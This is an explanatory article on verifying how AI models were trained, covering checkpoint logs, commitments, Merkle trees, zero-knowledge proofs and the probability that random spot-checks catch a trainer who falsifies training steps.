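# Checking part of an AI training run: random spot-checks and partial proofs in place of a full proof

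## Why check only part of a training run?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and for the largest language models it uses thousands of chips for months. The result is a file of weights. Nobody can tell just by reading that file which data the developers used, how long the computation ran, or whether they followed the recipe they describe.

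Verification of training aims to let an outsider check such claims. The trainer (cryptographers say "prover") trains the model and must convince others how it did so. The verifier checks the trainer's claims, using far less compute than the training took. For now, outsiders mostly take the trainer's word. Even the laws that single out models by their training compute rely on what trainers report about themselves, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in their June 2026 preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

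### Training as a chain of steps

Training proceeds in steps. In one step the trainer's chips run a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass), measure the error, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to it (the backward pass, whose result is the gradient), and shift every weight slightly to reduce the error. Most update rules also carry something over from one step to the next. A simple one, gradient descent with momentum, keeps a running average m of past gradients:

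m(t+1) = β · m(t) + (1 − β) · g(t)

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · m(t+1)

Here W(t) stands for the weights before step t, g(t) for the gradient on that step's batch, η for the learning rate and β for a number between 0 and 1. Two people who start from identical weights but different values of m will end up with different weights, so m belongs to the starting point as much as W does. The general name for such running averages and counters is the optimizer state, S. With B(t) for the batch, and the learning rate and other settings folded into the function F, a training step is

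(W(t+1), S(t+1)) = F(W(t), S(t), B(t))

and a run is this same function applied over and over, each output feeding the next input.

This structure makes partial checking possible. Anyone who holds the weights, the optimizer state and the batch for step 70,000 can check that step without rerunning the 69,999 steps before it. If every step is correct, each starts exactly where the previous one stopped, and the starting weights are the ones the trainer declared, then the final model must be the one that the declared procedure produces. If some steps go unchecked, that conclusion holds only with some probability.

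A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state at a given step. Checkpoints take up so much storage that trainers normally keep them only at intervals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, at about 810 gigabytes. Saving the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take about 81 petabytes, not counting optimizer state.

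### Commitments, Merkle roots and proofs

A training record is of little use to a verifier if the trainer can edit it after learning which parts will be checked. A commitment, a short value that fixes the data, makes any later change detectable. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties that cryptographers require. A commitment must reveal nothing about the data (hiding), and the party that made it must be unable to pass off different data as the original later (binding). Commitments usually rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string such that finding two files with the same string is infeasible in practice. A plain hash is binding, but to hide data that could be guessed, the trainer must also mix in a random value before hashing.

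To check a single batch against one hash of a whole dataset, the verifier needs the entire dataset. A Merkle tree avoids this. A trainer with eight batches hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single value called the Merkle root. To show later that batch 5 was among the eight, the trainer provides the batch and the three neighbouring hashes on the way up, and the verifier recomputes the root. The path grows by one hash each time the number of items doubles, so a tree over a billion items needs a path of about thirty hashes. In the scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the trainer publishes one hash before training starts, covering a description of the model architecture, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights.

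A trainer can commit to an invented checkpoint as easily as to a real one, so a commitment does not show that the data are genuine. It does prevent the trainer from changing the data afterwards. The verifier can therefore wait until the trainer has committed to the full record, called the transcript, and only then choose at random what to check.

The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. An honest trainer can always convince the verifier, while a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, verifying a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. They also warn that people in cryptocurrency often write "ZK" for any short proof, including ones that hide nothing.

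### Replaying a step or proving it

To replay a step, the verifier loads the checkpoint from which the step began, fetches the batch, runs the update on its own machines and compares the result with the record. This needs no exotic cryptography and takes roughly as much computation as the original step. But the verifier has to see the weights, optimizer state, data and code, which are most of what a leading AI company has to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests a "trusted cluster" for this purpose. The verifier supplies, secures and operates a small set of machines, while the trainer supervises their use and limits what information may leave them.

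Hardware is the other difficulty. Different makes of AI chip add up long sums in different orders and round differently, so a replay comes closest to the original on the same kind of chip. A verifier who distrusts the trainer's chip supplier may not want to use that chip. Emulating it in software is possible in principle, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

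With a proof, the trainer rather than the verifier does the extra work. The trainer keeps its data and weights private and hands over a short file, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports can be checked in milliseconds to seconds on ordinary equipment. The paper describes replaying checkpoints as taking little compute but giving only a statistical guarantee. That contrast is fair for a single step, but for a whole run it depends on how many steps are proved. A verifier who receives valid proofs for a random tenth of the steps has cryptographic assurance about those steps but only statistical evidence about the rest, which is also what sampled replay would provide.

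Replaying the whole training run would double the total compute. That increase is modest compared with the ones below, but the verifier is supposed to have far less compute than the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that trainers of the largest models will tolerate an overhead of a few percent, but not a doubling.

### What it costs to prove every step

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) described their proof of deep-learning training as the first. They trained an eight-layer network with just over 10 million parameters to classify small images from a standard collection, using 64 images per step. Generating the proof for each step took less than a second.

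Proof systems handle additions and multiplications well and almost everything else badly, but neural networks are full of functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sun and colleagues put much of their effort into this problem. In their method, the trainer commits to the absolute value Z′ of each input Z and to a sign bit K, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Then Z = Z′ · (2K − 1), the output is Z′ · K, and the gradient flowing back through the function is the incoming gradient times K. A random number chosen by the verifier merges these three multiplications into one equation. Because the trainer has committed to values at every layer boundary, the proof doesn't have to follow the order of training. The trainer can stack the same operation from many layers and steps and prove the stack at once.

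Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, addresses the length of training runs. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the trainer proves each iteration of gradient descent separately, then recursively combines the proofs into one compact proof that covers many iterations. The verifier doesn't have to handle many separate proofs, but the trainer still has to produce one for every step.

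Later systems handle the fine-tuning of language models, the short additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. They use low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that the trainer adjusts while the base model stays frozen. Xia and colleagues collect the figures reported by each system's developers. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step on one data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, plus several minutes to commit to the weights. VFT, a newer system, takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, with no model size reported. Xia and colleagues caution that the hardware, number formats and input lengths differ too much for direct comparison.

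A full proof may be practical for small jobs. Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at VeriLoRA's speed would take one GPU between a day and a half and three days, and a customer with a valuable model might well pay for that. Pre-training, the first stage that builds the base model, is much harder to prove in full because every weight changes at every step and there may be a hundred times as many steps or more.

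For training at that scale, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving has an overhead of roughly 500,000 times the training itself. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million would cost about $50 trillion to prove. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the proof would still cost $50 billion.

Xia and colleagues explain why proving training takes so much time and memory. AI chips are fast because they multiply imprecise 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use exact integers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof must also account for the weights and every intermediate value, including every activation and gradient. For one adapter step on a 7-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover works through the layers one at a time. The trainer must then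 commit to much of this data, and moving it on and off the chip also takes time.

The systems that need less computation also convert the model to fixed-point numbers to stay within exact arithmetic, so their proofs cover a close approximation of the computation that the GPU would normally run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the actual floating-point operations. By their figures, proving one matrix multiplication in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B without sampling, on 2,048 tokens of text, would involve about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, the elementary equations that a proof has to satisfy. They assume that 1,024 GPUs can process a billion constraints per second, so that single multiplication would take about fourteen hours, and the model has 126 layers with several such multiplications in each.

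They nonetheless argue that frontier training can be verified with a few percent of overhead on the training side, and they attribute the 500,000-fold figure to existing methods rather than to zero-knowledge proofs as such. Their design has not been built. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in native floating point, and they call this the riskiest item on their list. Much of the reduction in overhead comes from proving only part of the run. The verifier picks a few steps, and a few matrix entries within those steps, and the trainer proves those.

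### Ways to do less, and who would use them

A verifier can reduce the work in three ways. It can replay or prove only a random sample of steps, which is a spot-check in the strict sense. Baker and colleagues describe the replay version, in which trusted machines re-execute random segments of a run. The verifier can also check only the last stage and take the base model as given, as the adapter systems do. Or it can check only some of the layers or matrix entries within a step. A verifier can combine these methods freely, and each leaves a different part of the run unchecked.

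How much that matters depends on who wants the run checked. A customer who sends private data to a fine-tuning service worries about getting less than they agreed to. Xia and colleagues mention services that might skip part of the customer's data or use different settings. The reviewer of a scientific paper similarly wants to know whether the published recipe produces the published model. In both cases the suspected fault lies inside the declared run, the one the trainer submits for checking, and a random sample of its steps has a fair chance of including the fault if it affects enough of them.

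A regulator often has the opposite worry, that a company will report less compute than it used. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of around 10²⁵ operations of cumulative training compute for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which gives a company close to that line a reason to underreport. States that agreed to limit AI development would have an even stronger reason, and their rivals could enlist chip makers and cloud providers to help hide training. A random sample of the transcript can't include steps the trainer left out of it. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that declared uses of large computing clusters are accurate from checking that no large undeclared uses exist. They assign partial replay to the first task and other means to the second, such as power meters on the chips, records of who owns the hardware, and whistleblowers.

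## How is a training run recorded so that random steps can be checked later?

A verifier can replay a step, or demand a proof of it, long after it ran only if the trainer kept a suitable record while training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a log for this purpose in *Proof-of-Learning*, and later replay schemes build on it. The paper's intended uses were settling who owns a copied model and checking outside machines that do part of the training for a model's owner.

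### What Proof-of-Learning logs and checks

The trainer saves the weights every k steps. For every step it also logs which examples made up the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. After training, the trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A trainer with a private dataset hands over examples only for the steps that the verifier asks about. The hashes stop the trainer from inventing examples afterwards to fit the recorded weights.

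The verifier can check the steps between two checkpoints without saved weights for each step. It loads a checkpoint, reruns the next k steps on the logged batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A serious fault in any of those steps should make the two differ.

The size of k is limited because GPUs do not round identically every time, and the differences grow with the length of the replay. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 epochs (passes through its data) of 390 steps each. When they reran the whole training from the same start on the same batches, the result was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. Rerunning from checkpoints saved about once per epoch kept the error well below that. Developers commonly save that often anyway, so the log needed no extra storage.

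Sparse checkpoints make each check longer, though. With one checkpoint per epoch, the verifier has to rerun a whole epoch to check any part of it, so checking one stretch in every epoch means repeating all 78,000 steps. If the trainer saves after every step, checking one stretch per epoch takes only 200 steps, but the trainer has to store 78,000 copies of the weights. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the trainer stores 2,000 copies and the verifier reruns 7,800 steps, a tenth of the original work.

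In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the verifier picks the stretches with the largest updates instead of choosing at random. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, sorts these distances within each epoch, and replays the largest few. Honest updates tend to be small, because large ones overshoot, whereas a forger who wants to save work is likely to leave a big jump somewhere. To test this, the team joined two genuine pieces of training into one false record: a short run from a random start, and a brief fine-tuning of somebody else's finished model. The only fault was the jump between the pieces, which was far larger than any honest update. Replaying the largest update in each epoch, 200 steps in total, would expose it. A random sample of 200 steps would have only a 1 in 390 chance of including it. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*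 (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, reports that replaying one or two updates per epoch was enough to catch the forgeries the team tried.

The paper acknowledges that checking the largest updates is a predictable rule, because the trainer writes the record that determines which updates are largest. A trainer who knows how many updates per epoch the verifier will replay can make sure that the largest ones are all genuine, so that the verifier never reaches the false one. The paper suggests replaying more updates, adding some random ones, or occasionally checking that the model's performance is plausible. Random checks are much worse at finding a single bad step, but the trainer can't control which updates are selected.

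The starting weights need a separate check. Otherwise someone could take a stolen model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random start. Jia and colleagues accept either weights that come with their own verified record or random weights that pass a statistical test against the declared distribution. On average, seven training steps on ResNet-20, or a single step on the larger ResNet-50, were enough for at least one layer to fail the test.

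### From the first commitment to the verdict

In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer publishes the log only after training ends. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer commit to its records throughout the run. Their design checks steps with proofs instead of replaying them, but the same records would work for either method.

Before training, the trainer writes a machine-readable description of one training step. It lists the layers, the optimizer, the batch size, the number formats, the order in which chips add up partial sums, and the seeds for shuffling the data and any other randomness. The trainer keeps this description private but includes its hash in the single commitment it publishes before the run. That commitment also fixes the dataset. The dataset and the shuffling seed together determine which examples go into each step, so the trainer can't later search for batches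 that make a false record fit.

Before training starts, the verifier also picks a random value, the audit seed, and publishes a commitment to it. The commitment is hiding, so the trainer can't learn the seed during the run, and binding, so the verifier can't swap the seed later to target or spare particular steps. The audit seed is unrelated to the training seed, which the trainer chooses and which controls only the training.

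The next step is an opening test, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the genesis proof. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one full training step on them from the initial weights and proves the result. Until then, the trainer has only stated publicly what it intends to do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, or about $1,000 with a smaller opening batch.

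During training, a background process on the GPUs hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. For a model of this size that is about 35 gigabytes of data per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect optimised hashing to slow training by 0.5 to 1.5 percent, though they have not measured it at that scale. The trainer also commits to the weights and optimizer state after each step, C(t), and links these commitments in a chain:

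A(t) = H( A(t−1), C(t), h(t), t )

Here H is a hash function, A(0) comes from the commitment made before training, and h(t) is a fingerprint of the traffic between the trainer's machines, which a device on the network records. Each link depends on the one before it, so changing the record of step 40,000 would change every later link, including the last. When training ends, the verifier signs the last link, which fixes the record of the whole run.

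The chain fixes what the trainer recorded and in what order, but the steps could still be wrong or fail to join up. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the second problem in its own scheme, which lets scientists check one another's training runs. A scientist could commit stretches from one run and submit the model from another. To prevent this, the verifier can compare the hash at the end of each stretch with the hash at the start of the next, and the last hash with the hash of the submitted model, without replaying any training.

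The verifier reveals the audit seed only after the freeze, and anyone can check it against the commitment from before training. The seed is fed into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. These outputs determine which steps, layers and matrix entries the trainer must prove.

For each of these steps, the trainer loads the saved weights, reruns the step on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate values to a proof program. The program confirms that the values match the committed Merkle roots and that the sampled operations are correct. If the check is done by replay instead, the trainer gives the verifier the checkpoint, the batch and the Merkle paths, and the verifier reruns the steps. Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier replay ten stretches of 50 steps each.

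Replaying a small fraction of the steps can still reveal a lot of the training data. By a formula from Jia and colleagues, replaying one step per epoch of the ResNet-20 run, or 1 step in 390, would show the verifier about 40 percent of the training examples.

### Why the draw has to come last

Random checks are only useful if the trainer can't predict which steps will be checked. Otherwise, it could compute those steps honestly, make up the rest, and pass every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the verifier sign the last link of the chain before revealing the seed.

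A hidden seed works between two parties, but outsiders have to trust that the verifier did not leak it. Public randomness removes the need for that trust. In the SciCheck design, the trainer posts its commitment to a blockchain-style ledger, and the steps to check are then drawn using a value that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of the next block. Neither side knows the draw beforehand, and afterwards anyone can recompute it. The two sides have to agree on the rule in advance, including which block to use, or the trainer could wait for a block that suits it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow a public source of randomness in place of the hidden seed, provided the parties register the rule before the period it covers.

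Even an unpredictable draw is not enough if the trainer can keep trying. Suppose a check catches a certain fault 95 percent of the time. A trainer who can submit fourteen faulty records, each with a fresh draw, then has a better than even chance of getting one through. If the seed were a hash of the finished record, the trainer could get a new draw by making any trivial change to the record, and could try thousands of draws without retraining. The randomness therefore has to come from outside the record, and the verifier has to count attempts.

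The published designs only partly address how to count attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a trainer who backs out after seeing the random draw as non-compliant. In SciCheck, the scientist posts a full plan before each run they want verified, and the ledger keeps every plan with its verdict, so a reader can see that the accepted run was, say, the fourth attempt. But the scientist may post as many new plans as they like after rejections. That suits research, where a run may fall short for innocent reasons. A regulator would need a stricter rule that allows one registered attempt per run and records any restart from an earlier checkpoint as part of the same attempt.

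### A missing step counts as a failed step

The signed chain fixes the hashes, but it does not show that the trainer still has the files that were hashed. A trainer will eventually fail to produce a step that the seed picked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues insist that the verifier must then reject the run and never draw a replacement step. They apply the same rule to late proofs and failed replays.

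This strict rule is harsh on an honest trainer who has lost a disk, but the trainer can protect itself by using some extra storage for backups. Under a lenient rule, a dishonest trainer could claim to have lost the data for every bad step the verifier drew, until the verifier drew a good one. Dishonest runs would then always pass, however many steps the verifier drew.

### Storing enough to answer

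The public part of the record is small. It contains six 32-byte hashes for each of 126 layers, which is about 24 kilobytes per step, or 2.4 gigabytes over 100,000 steps. The private part, which the trainer needs to answer questions about any step, is much larger. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights at 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a complete checkpoint would be about three times as large as the weights alone if the trainer stored everything at the same precision.

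Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer keep the weights from only the last 100 steps or so and delete older ones. They consider the storage this needs modest compared with what large clusters already have. Because the trainer no longer has most of the weights at the end of training, the verifier can't rely on a single random draw then and must challenge each window separately. The verifier commits to a seed before the window opens, and reveals it only after the window closes and a signed, timestamped certificate fixes the window's last link. The trainer must answer by a deadline, before it deletes anything it needs for the answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that their security bound for a single final draw does not apply to this version, which needs its own analysis.

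Proving a single step takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, much longer than a 100-step window lasts. At the assumed speed of about one second per step, the window would last less than two minutes, and even at a full minute per step it would last only 100 minutes. To keep the whole window until the proof is ready, the trainer would have to store many more steps. Otherwise, it would have to copy the steps drawn for checking elsewhere and delete the others, and the verifier would have to accept that arrangement.

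The trainer could instead save a checkpoint perhaps every thousand steps and recompute the weights in between when the verifier asks for them. This works only if the recomputed weights match the original commitments bit for bit, so the trainer must also save and commit to the optimizer state, the position in the data, the state of every random process, and the exact software and number formats. A 100,000-step run would have 100 such checkpoints, and their weights alone would take up 81 terabytes.

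The more steps the verifier draws, the more the trainer has to recompute. With checkpoints a thousand steps apart, the trainer reruns 500 steps on average to reach a random step from the checkpoint before it. Ten draws would mean rerunning about 5 percent of the run. A thousand draws would hit every interval about ten times, so the trainer would repeat roughly nine-tenths of its training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a thousand drawn steps as their working example, which would push the overhead far above a few percent at this spacing. Sparse checkpoints therefore work best when the verifier wants only a few draws from anywhere in a finished run, and windows are better for many draws.

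Nguyen and colleagues apply the window idea to epochs. The trainer divides the run into short stretches. At the end of each epoch, it hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root to the ledger. The next block determines which stretches the trainer must keep, and the trainer deletes the rest. From the size of a real checkpoint, they calculate that this takes 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint until the end, for networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They have not built the ledger part. The saving depends on having many epochs, and a large language model may go through most of its pre-training data only about once. The trainer would then have to set its windows by number of steps.

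Revealing draws during the run creates another problem, which Nguyen and colleagues found in their own scheme. If the verifier has promised exactly ten draws for the whole run and all ten have come up by the middle, the trainer knows that nobody will check the second half. Setting a quota for every window, as the rolling-window design does, avoids this. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose that the verifier decide independently whether to check each stretch, with the same fixed probability each time. The total number of checks then varies from run to run, and the trainer can't use past draws to predict later ones.

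## What is the chance that sampling catches a dishonest trainer?

A step is false if its recorded result differs from what the declared procedure produces from the recorded starting point. A trainer can avoid a large amount of training with only a few false steps. In Jia and colleagues' spliced record, for example, only the jump between the two pieces was false. The chance of detection depends on how many false steps there are, how many steps the verifier samples, and how closely it checks each one. We first assume that a false step always fails the verifier's check and that the trainer can't predict which steps will be sampled.

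### The miss probability

Suppose a record has N steps, of which F are false, and let f = F/N be the false fraction. The verifier draws k steps at random. Each draw lands on a genuine step with probability 1 − f, so if the draws are independent, the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − f)^k

A sensible verifier doesn't check the same step twice, which improves its odds slightly. Each genuine step it draws leaves fewer genuine steps behind, so the next draw is a little more likely to hit a false one. The exact miss probability is then

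(N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − F − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

Each factor in this product is at most 1 − f, so the product is at most (1 − f)^k. It is also at most (1 − k/N)^F, because each false step has probability 1 − k/N of being left out of the sample. The second bound is easier to use when the trainer has falsified only a few steps.

To find out how many draws are needed, choose the largest miss probability m that the verifier will accept and solve for k:

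k ≥ ln(1/m) / −ln(1 − f), which is roughly ln(1/m) / f when f is small

For 99 percent detection, ln(100) is about 4.6, so the verifier needs about 4.6/f draws.

| False fraction of steps | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection | Draws for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

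The last row overstates the number of draws needed for short runs. In a run of 100,000 steps, 0.01 percent is ten steps, and the exact formula gives about 36,900 draws for 99 percent detection instead of 46,050. The two formulas nearly agree when the sample is a small part of the run.

For a given fraction f of false steps, the chance that k random draws miss them all, (1 − f)^k, does not depend on the length of the run. If 1 percent of the steps are false, 459 draws give a 99 percent chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 10,000 steps or 10 million. This makes sampling attractive for very long runs. But a trainer may need only a fixed number of false steps to achieve a particular purpose, however long the run is. A thousand false steps are 1 percent of a run of 100,000 steps but only 0.01 percent of a run of 10 million, where the verifier would need about a hundred times as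 many draws.

### A run of 100,000 steps

Suppose the verifier draws 1,000 steps from a run of 100,000, so that each step has a 1 percent chance of being checked.

| False steps in the run | Chance that the verifier draws at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Sampling will almost certainly catch a trainer who fakes a large part of the run, but it will almost certainly miss one who needs only a single false step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that in their own scheme, the chance of catching one carefully chosen bad step is roughly the number of sampled steps divided by the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 steps, the verifier would have to check 99,000 to catch that step 99 percent of the time.

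The verifier can also use the table in reverse. Suppose it checks 1,000 steps and all pass. A run with 300 or more false steps would have failed at least 95 percent of the time, so the verifier can exclude such a run at 95 percent confidence. It can't exclude a run with 100 false steps, which would pass more than a third of the time. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the 95 percent upper limit on the false fraction as about 3/k after k clean checks.

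That confidence level describes how the audit performs on dishonest runs. It does not mean that this run has a 95 percent chance of being honest, because that chance also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 10 percent chance that the trainer slipped in 100 false steps and a 90 percent chance that the run is honest. After 1,000 clean checks, the regulator should lower the 10 percent to about 4 percent, which would probably still worry someone who was worried before the audit.

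### Drawing stretches and windows

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on their small networks. The dishonest scientist trained honestly for the first 90, 70 or 50 percent of the steps, then filled the rest of the record with repeated commitments to the last genuine checkpoint. The verifier replayed ten random stretches of each run. By the formula, at most 35 percent of runs with a tenth of their steps fabricated should pass, 3 percent of those with three-tenths, and 0.1 percent of those with half. The measured pass rates were 31 to 49 percent, 2 to 4 percent, and zero.

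The worst result, 22 passes out of 45, came from an image classifier. In 21 of the 45 runs the verifier never drew a fabricated stretch, although by the exact formula this should happen in only 30 percent of runs. A count that high would occur by chance one or two times in a hundred, which is not very surprising given that the team tested nine combinations of network and fabricated share. In the remaining pass, the verifier did draw a stretch containing fabricated steps, but the scientist had honestly computed 35 of its 50 steps, and the replay matched the record within the tolerance. The formula doesn't account for such cases because it assumes that a false stretch always fails.

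Replaying stretches instead of single steps also changes the odds, even when the total work is the same. Suppose the verifier checks the 100,000-step run by replaying 20 random stretches of 50 steps, or 1,000 steps in all, and 1,000 of the run's steps are false. If the false steps lie side by side, they fill 20 of the 2,000 stretches, and the verifier has an 18 percent chance of drawing at least one of those. Replaying 1,000 steps drawn individually would catch the trainer almost every time. If the false steps are scattered so that 1,000 different stretches contain one each, half of all stretches are bad, and the chance that 20 draws miss them all is below one in a million. The verifier doesn't know how the false steps are arranged, so it has to plan for them lying side by side. Longer stretches let the trainer store fewer checkpoints, but for the same amount of replay they lower the chance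 of catching false steps that lie side by side.

The same trade-off appears in a scheme for auditing cloud fine-tuning in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The scheme divides a run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few steps. The customer has a sample of blocks recomputed inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and where outsiders can confirm which program is running. Jin and colleagues note that smaller blocks give better odds of catching a dishonest provider for the same share of recomputed work. But they also create more boundaries, and the provider has to hash and store the intermediate values at each one.

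Drawing a fixed number of steps from each window, as rolling storage requires, never lowers the chance of detection and sometimes raises it. Suppose a run has 1,000 windows of 100 steps, and the verifier draws one step from each. If 100 false steps fill a single window, the verifier is certain to find one, whereas 1,000 random draws from the whole run would find one 63 percent of the time. If the false steps are spread over 100 windows, the chance is 63 percent with either method. With k draws and a fraction f of the steps false, the probability of missing them all is at most (1 − f)^k, however the trainer arranges them.

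### When a sampled step gets only a partial check

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier also samples layers and matrix entries within the steps it draws. A dishonest record could get through at any of these levels, or because the cryptography fails. They add up the chances of every way a false record could pass, which puts a ceiling on the total:

P(pass) ≤ (1 − f)^k + k · (1 − a)^l + k · l · n · (1 − b)^e + (1 + k) · ε_proof + ε_seed + N · ε_hash + ε_other

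The term (1 − f)^k is the chance that the sample misses every false step.

The next term covers the case where the verifier draws a false step but checks none of its false layers. If the trainer falsified a fraction a of the step's layers and the verifier draws l layers, it misses all the false ones with probability at most (1 − a)^l. This could happen at any of the k sampled steps, so the formula multiplies this bound by k.

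In the third term, n is the number of matrix multiplications the verifier checks in each layer, b is the fraction of wrong entries in a falsified result, and e is the number of entries the verifier draws from each result.

The last terms in the formula are cryptographic. ε_proof is the chance that the trainer can produce a valid-looking proof of a false statement. The formula counts it once for each sampled step and once for the opening test. ε_seed covers the chance that the trainer predicts the audit seed before the record is frozen or that the verifier swaps the seed afterwards. ε_hash is the chance that somebody finds two different sets of data with the same commitment. The formula counts it once per step because the trainer commits at every step. ε_other covers forged signatures and weaknesses in the pseudorandom function that turns the seed into a list of checks.

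If 1 percent of training steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 steps misses all of them with a probability of about 4.3 in 100,000. Checking only some of the entries in each matrix adds far less risk. If 1 percent of a matrix's entries are wrong, the 4,605 entries that the design samples miss all of them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, and the total stays below one in a trillion even across several million checked multiplications. The cryptographic terms are also very small, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues decline to give one overall security figure for them. Stronger cryptography would therefore barely change the overall risk, while doubling the sample to 2,000 steps would cut the chance of missing every false step to about two in a billion. That chance falls to zero only if the trainer proves every step, which the researchers list as a possible later upgrade.

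The paper calls the step term dominant, but this is true only if the layer term is also small, and the paper doesn't state how many layers are checked per step to get the figure of 4.3 in 100,000. That number matters because a trainer could falsify one layer out of 126 and leave the rest of the step correct. A verifier who opened half the layers of each sampled step would miss the false layer half the time. The layer term would then be 1,000 × ½ = 500, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

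Adding up the terms is too crude in such cases. A better estimate uses d, the chance that a false step fails its check once the verifier has drawn it. Each draw then exposes the trainer with probability f · d, and the miss probability is

(1 − f·d)^k

If the verifier opens all 126 layers of each sampled step, d is close to 1 and the trainer's chance of passing is about 4.3 in 100,000, as before. If it opens half of them, d is ½ and the trainer passes about 0.7 percent of the time. If it opens one random layer per step, d is 1/126 and the trainer passes 92 percent of the time. All three figures assume that 1 percent of steps are false and that the verifier samples 1,000 steps.

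Opening every layer means proving the whole step. At about $14,000 per proof, proving 1,000 steps would cost $14 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a cheaper audit plan with only ten proofs of full steps and thousands of narrower checks. The ten full proofs alone would have about a one in ten chance of catching a run in which 1 percent of the steps are false. The narrower checks raise that chance a great deal if the false steps are wrong throughout, but much less if the trainer altered only one layer in each.

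### Checking some steps more often than others

A verifier may suspect that some parts of a run are more tempting to falsify than others. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this case. The paper covers differentially private training, in which the trainer clips each example's contribution and adds random noise to every update, so that no single person's data leaves a clear trace in the model. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a trainer has a reason to skip it while still claiming the protection. In the paper's design, the trainer's GPU computes the gradients. A trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor adds the noise and, after each gradient arrives, decides at random whether to recompute that gradient.

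If the verifier checks step t with probability p(t), independently of the others, then

P(caught) = 1 − the product of (1 − p(t)) over all false steps t

If each step is checked with the same probability p, the chance of catching a trainer with F false steps is 1 − (1 − p)^F. Ge and colleagues check a tenth of the steps, which catches a trainer with 50 false steps 99.5 percent of the time. On their language tasks, this checking slowed training by 4 to 15 percent. Running all of the training inside the protected environment would have taken eight to nine times as long as ordinary GPU training.

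They suggest using more of the same checking budget on the phases where a false step would benefit the trainer most. In their simulations, interference changed the final model most when it came about a tenth or a fifth of the way through training, depending on the model.

Concentrating the checks on one phase can greatly raise the chance of catching false steps there, but it lowers the chance elsewhere. Suppose the verifier of the 100,000-step run, which makes 1,000 checks on average, uses half of them on a sensitive phase of 10,000 steps. Each step in that phase then has a 5 percent chance of being checked, and every other step has a chance of about 0.56 percent. If the trainer puts 50 false steps in the sensitive phase, the verifier catches it 92 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent under equal rates. If the trainer puts them anywhere else, the verifier catches it 24 percent of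 the time.

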